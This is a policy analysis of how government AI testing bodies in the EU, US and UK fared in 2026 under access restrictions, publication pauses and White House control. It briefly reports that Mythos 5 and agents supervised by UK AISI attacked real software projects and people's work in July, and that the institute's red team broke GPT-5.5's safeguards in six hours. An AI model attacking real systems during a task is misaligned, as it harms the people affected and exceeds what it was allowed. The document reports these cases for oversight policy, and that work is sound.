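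The Office needs people who know how to use its right of access. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise the Office on testing, among other things, and has set up a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Advisers can judge whether a test is sound, but someone still has to build and run it. Hiring outside evaluators would fill that gap quickly if the Office had staff able to judge their work.

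The Office has begun by drafting a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from the provider. It showed the draft to 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* applies the scores to the outside evaluators whom providers must involve in assessing their own models. The Office could also use the scores to choose its own contractors, which would give it a formal way of judging testers, something neither Britain nor America has published.

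Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the EU AI Office still relies largely on providers' own ideas of what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena wants providers to have to fill in a public list of these choices. That would help the Office ask better questions, but the Office would need its own testers to know whether a company had stopped testing too early.

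Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. The Commission is still asking how that could work. In November 2026 it invited proposals for a January workshop on evaluators with employee-like access. Its questions include who should grade these evaluators, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a company could delay or black out their findings.

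## What happened when access and publication were restricted in 2026

The EU AI Office can order a developer to give its testers access to a model, but British and American testers need the developer's consent. In 2026 they learned that they might also need White House approval. That year the Trump administration removed a director of CAISI after four days, told the centre to stop publishing reports on models, and asked American companies not to give UK AISI access to new models. Each step removed one thing an institute relies on and left the others in place, so the year is a good test of what the institutes can do without each of them.

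### CAISI from April to July

Collin Burns became CAISI's director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Chris Fall replaced Burns. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly, according to a senior Commerce official cited by Reuters. If that is right, the White House was involved in running CAISI before it issued any of the later instructions.

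In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no reason. Transformer's sources said that the testing continued, but outsiders could no longer confirm which companies had signed.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and its scheme for testing models before release is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. That helps to explain why security agencies got a leading role. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the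 Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

CAISI was not one of the three agencies. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two main differences between the signed order and a rejected May draft. The signed order added the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, to the officials consulted, and it cut the government's access to covered models ahead of other trusted partners from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

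A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo linked the instruction to fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing and share its results inside the government. People familiar with the matter told the paper that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

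Under the order, the NSA's director now decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). As an intelligence agency, the NSA will probably share much less than CAISI, which belongs to a standards agency whose work is largely publishing.

Fall left in July, after three months. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna called this a resignation in one place and, citing press reports, an ousting in another (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting head. Khanna had read that a permanent nominee was several weeks away, but Raman still held both jobs in November.

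### What CAISI published after June

CAISI published three more model assessments after the June instruction. It completed its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it in mid-July. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Yet ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

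All three assessments were of Chinese models. Most likely, the instruction covered only reports on American models, or officials made exceptions for Chinese ones, which the president had told CAISI to evaluate in his AI Action Plan. Budd, a Republican, had asked Kratsios and Cairncross in a 30 June letter to let CAISI publish, and had praised its work on DeepSeek in particular. His letter may have helped, although CAISI was about to finish the GLM-5.2 report anyway.

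The Associated Press's statement is therefore too broad, and a lack of new assessments in the autumn would not prove it. About seven weeks passed between the GLM-5.3 assessment and the story, which is shorter than the gaps in CAISI's published assessments before GLM-5.2 (eleven weeks) and GLM-5.3 (eight weeks). The centre is also still taking comments on its draft guide to measuring uplift, so it has not stopped issuing documents on method.

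CAISI's public judgment of new American models did disappear. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 described CAISI's findings, but the main part of its September card for GPT-6 Astra has no section from CAISI. The centre may have tested Astra and reported only to other officials. Some of this silence began before the instruction, because CAISI's last full public reports on American models seem to be the two it wrote with UK AISI in 2024.

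The GLM-5.2 report also weakens the security argument for the pause. To show how far the Chinese model lagged, CAISI published hacking scores for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the model that had worried officials in June. CAISI would have had to omit these scores if they were too dangerous to publish. Officials seem to have been more concerned with which company's model a report was about than with the figures in it.

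### Britain's loss of early access

Developers had delayed UK AISI's access to models before 2026. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the institute that access. That dispute eased as the companies began to cooperate, whereas in 2026 the obstacle was another government.

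In June, the United States put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and cut off foreign users. It lifted the controls soon afterwards, and UK AISI was running Mythos 5 again by late July. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations only. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

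On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the models in question as those launched on 22 September. The request came from Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

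On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the change (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and adds that the restored access also covers unreleased Google DeepMind models.

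The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It understates how long UK AISI went without Mythos 5.1, which was already 40 days when the Telegraph's report appeared. It may also be too short for the three models of 22 September, because the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it. These accounts do not establish whether UK AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

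UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This fits poorly with a senior official's statement to Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra early, or the White House may have pressed Anthropic harder than OpenAI. Either way, UK AISI could not have predicted which model it would get.

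UK AISI could still do a good deal during those weeks. Its staff could test any model on general sale as ordinary customers, using their own private tasks. The White House had no control over open-weight models. UK AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro that summer and planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights. The institute also had the records of its earlier work. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examines why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July. Anthropic had analysed the same question separately. For about the first week of the 17 days, UK AISI could not have run its most dangerous hacking tests on any model, because the pause it had imposed after that incident lasted until 1 October.

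The institute lost the chance to find weaknesses that the developer could fix before release. In April, its red team had broken the safeguards on GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI changed them. If Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol had a similar flaw, the model was released with it. Without the companies' help, the institute also could not switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability.

### The move to the White House

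The plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House became public on 12 October, a day after the news about Britain. That month Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal work on the technology.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story mentions departures from the centre but doesn't say how many people left. The administration also kept the testing rules private. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to give key documents about the voluntary scheme to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September.

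### Were the restrictions justified?

The White House wanted to go first so that it could secure American systems before partners received the models (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). This is a serious argument, because GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system within two days, and a government has reason to want its own defenders to have such a model first. The White House could also have cited UK AISI's record, though it does not seem to have done so. In July, agents under the institute's supervision had attacked real people's work, and most of them were running on an American model.

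But UK AISI never holds a copy of a closed model, because the developer keeps it on its own computers. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies themselves could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models, which would be a far larger leak. Britain is also an ally, and its institute has an agreement with CAISI to share research and tests. The two governments could test a model at the same time, as they did with GPT-5.5, and the developer would get their findings sooner.

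The case for keeping some material secret is strong. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network would help attackers, and the NSA knows things about such attacks that no civilian agency does. Budd accepts this and asks that the NSA and CAISI work together. He also argues that published findings help the companies and private testers who build models and benchmarks. CAISI can withhold attack details and still publish scores, as it did for GLM-5.2.

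Supporters of the move to the White House have the best evidence, because CAISI had little influence where it was. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days before the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials afterwards. But Transformer concludes that the tests hardly affected the outcome, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders fought over. Nobody in the government has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross may at least be listened to, and the Associated Press found people who thought the centre might also get more money.

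Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, which Trump has asked to undertake "tremendous self-policing". The evidence so far does not show altered findings, since British and Japanese testers got results on GLM-5.2 similar to CAISI's. However, outsiders could make that comparison only because CAISI had published its figures. An official who wanted to hide an awkward result about an American model could simply withhold it. The pause on publication therefore does more damage than the new reporting line, because outsiders could still check the work of a centre that answered to the White House but published its results.

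### What each institute lost and kept

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Two directors gone by July, then an acting head | Unaffected by the US request |
| Publication | No reports on new American models, agreements page removed | Continued |
| Early access to American models | Continued, by Transformer's account in July | Interrupted in September and October |
| Staff | Some departures, number unknown | More than 100 technical experts in October |
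| Testing tools | Kept | Kept |
| Tests of open-weight models | Three published after June | Continued |

CAISI kept its access but lost much of its ability to publish, while UK AISI continued publishing despite losing access for a few weeks. Both could still test open-weight models, which required nobody's permission. This supports the view that the institutes have skills of their own, though a year-long interruption would have been a harsher test.

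A long interruption would do more harm because testers' skills and tools go out of date. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by several months, so a team limited to them would encounter each new ability well after the public did. UK AISI would not fall that far behind because it could buy access to publicly sold models, but the models' refusals would interfere with its tests. By December the institute had resumed work with new American models, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest simulated network.

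The effect of Fall's departure is harder to judge. Staff can test models without a director, and CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 report just before Fall left and its GLM-5.3 report afterward. But directors negotiate with companies and argue for publication, and an acting head who also runs NIST has less time to do either.

### What a legal right of access would change

The day after access returned, Narayan gave a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), in which he argued that a state needs expertise as well as laws. He recalled that early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until Britain set up a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. The example also supports the view that expertise needs legal powers, because the act that created the inspectors let them enter a working mill without the owner's permission, whereas UK AISI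 has expertise but no right of entry.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the amendments that Butcher describes would only make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. They would not give UK AISI a right to test models, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri confirm would require legislation. A right of access would have helped most in 2024, when the companies themselves were slow to provide it, because the institute could have set a deadline and penalised any developer that missed it.

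A British law requiring developers to hand over their models would have worked less well in September 2026. Parliament can most easily regulate models sold in Britain, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The law could more easily have covered Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But because the White House was also asking Anthropic and OpenAI to wait, they would probably have delayed their British launches until both governments were satisfied. The delay would have protected British users from untested models, but they would have got the models later, and UK AISI would not have got them any sooner.

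A right of access would solve a smaller problem in the United States. The government already has strong influence over American developers, as it showed when it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. CAISI's trouble in 2026 came from its own government, and a law compelling companies to open their models would not have stopped officials from silencing the centre. To prevent that, Congress would have to require CAISI to publish, or limit the grounds on which a president could remove its director. The House bill would write CAISI into law, which Transformer argues would help protect it from a hostile administration. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety.

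The wording of any legal right to access would matter as much as its existence. A company could satisfy a law that required only "access" by opening an ordinary customer account two days before launch. A useful law would have to specify the model version, the number of days, whether the safeguards are off, whether testers can read the model's full reasoning, and what they may publish. Even then, a company might provide only what the law required. Voluntary access can come faster, as it did when UK AISI got early access to Mythos Preview, but a single request from the White House was enough to interrupt it. A legal right would serve best as a minimum when an agreement fails.

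A more modest law would avoid the conflict with Washington. Britain could require UK AISI to tell Parliament whenever a developer releases a leading model without letting the institute test it first. The public learned about the Mythos 5.1 case from the Financial Times, about a week after the model's launch. A duty to report would not have given the institute access to the model, but MPs would have heard from the institute itself, and ministers would have had to explain what they were doing about it.
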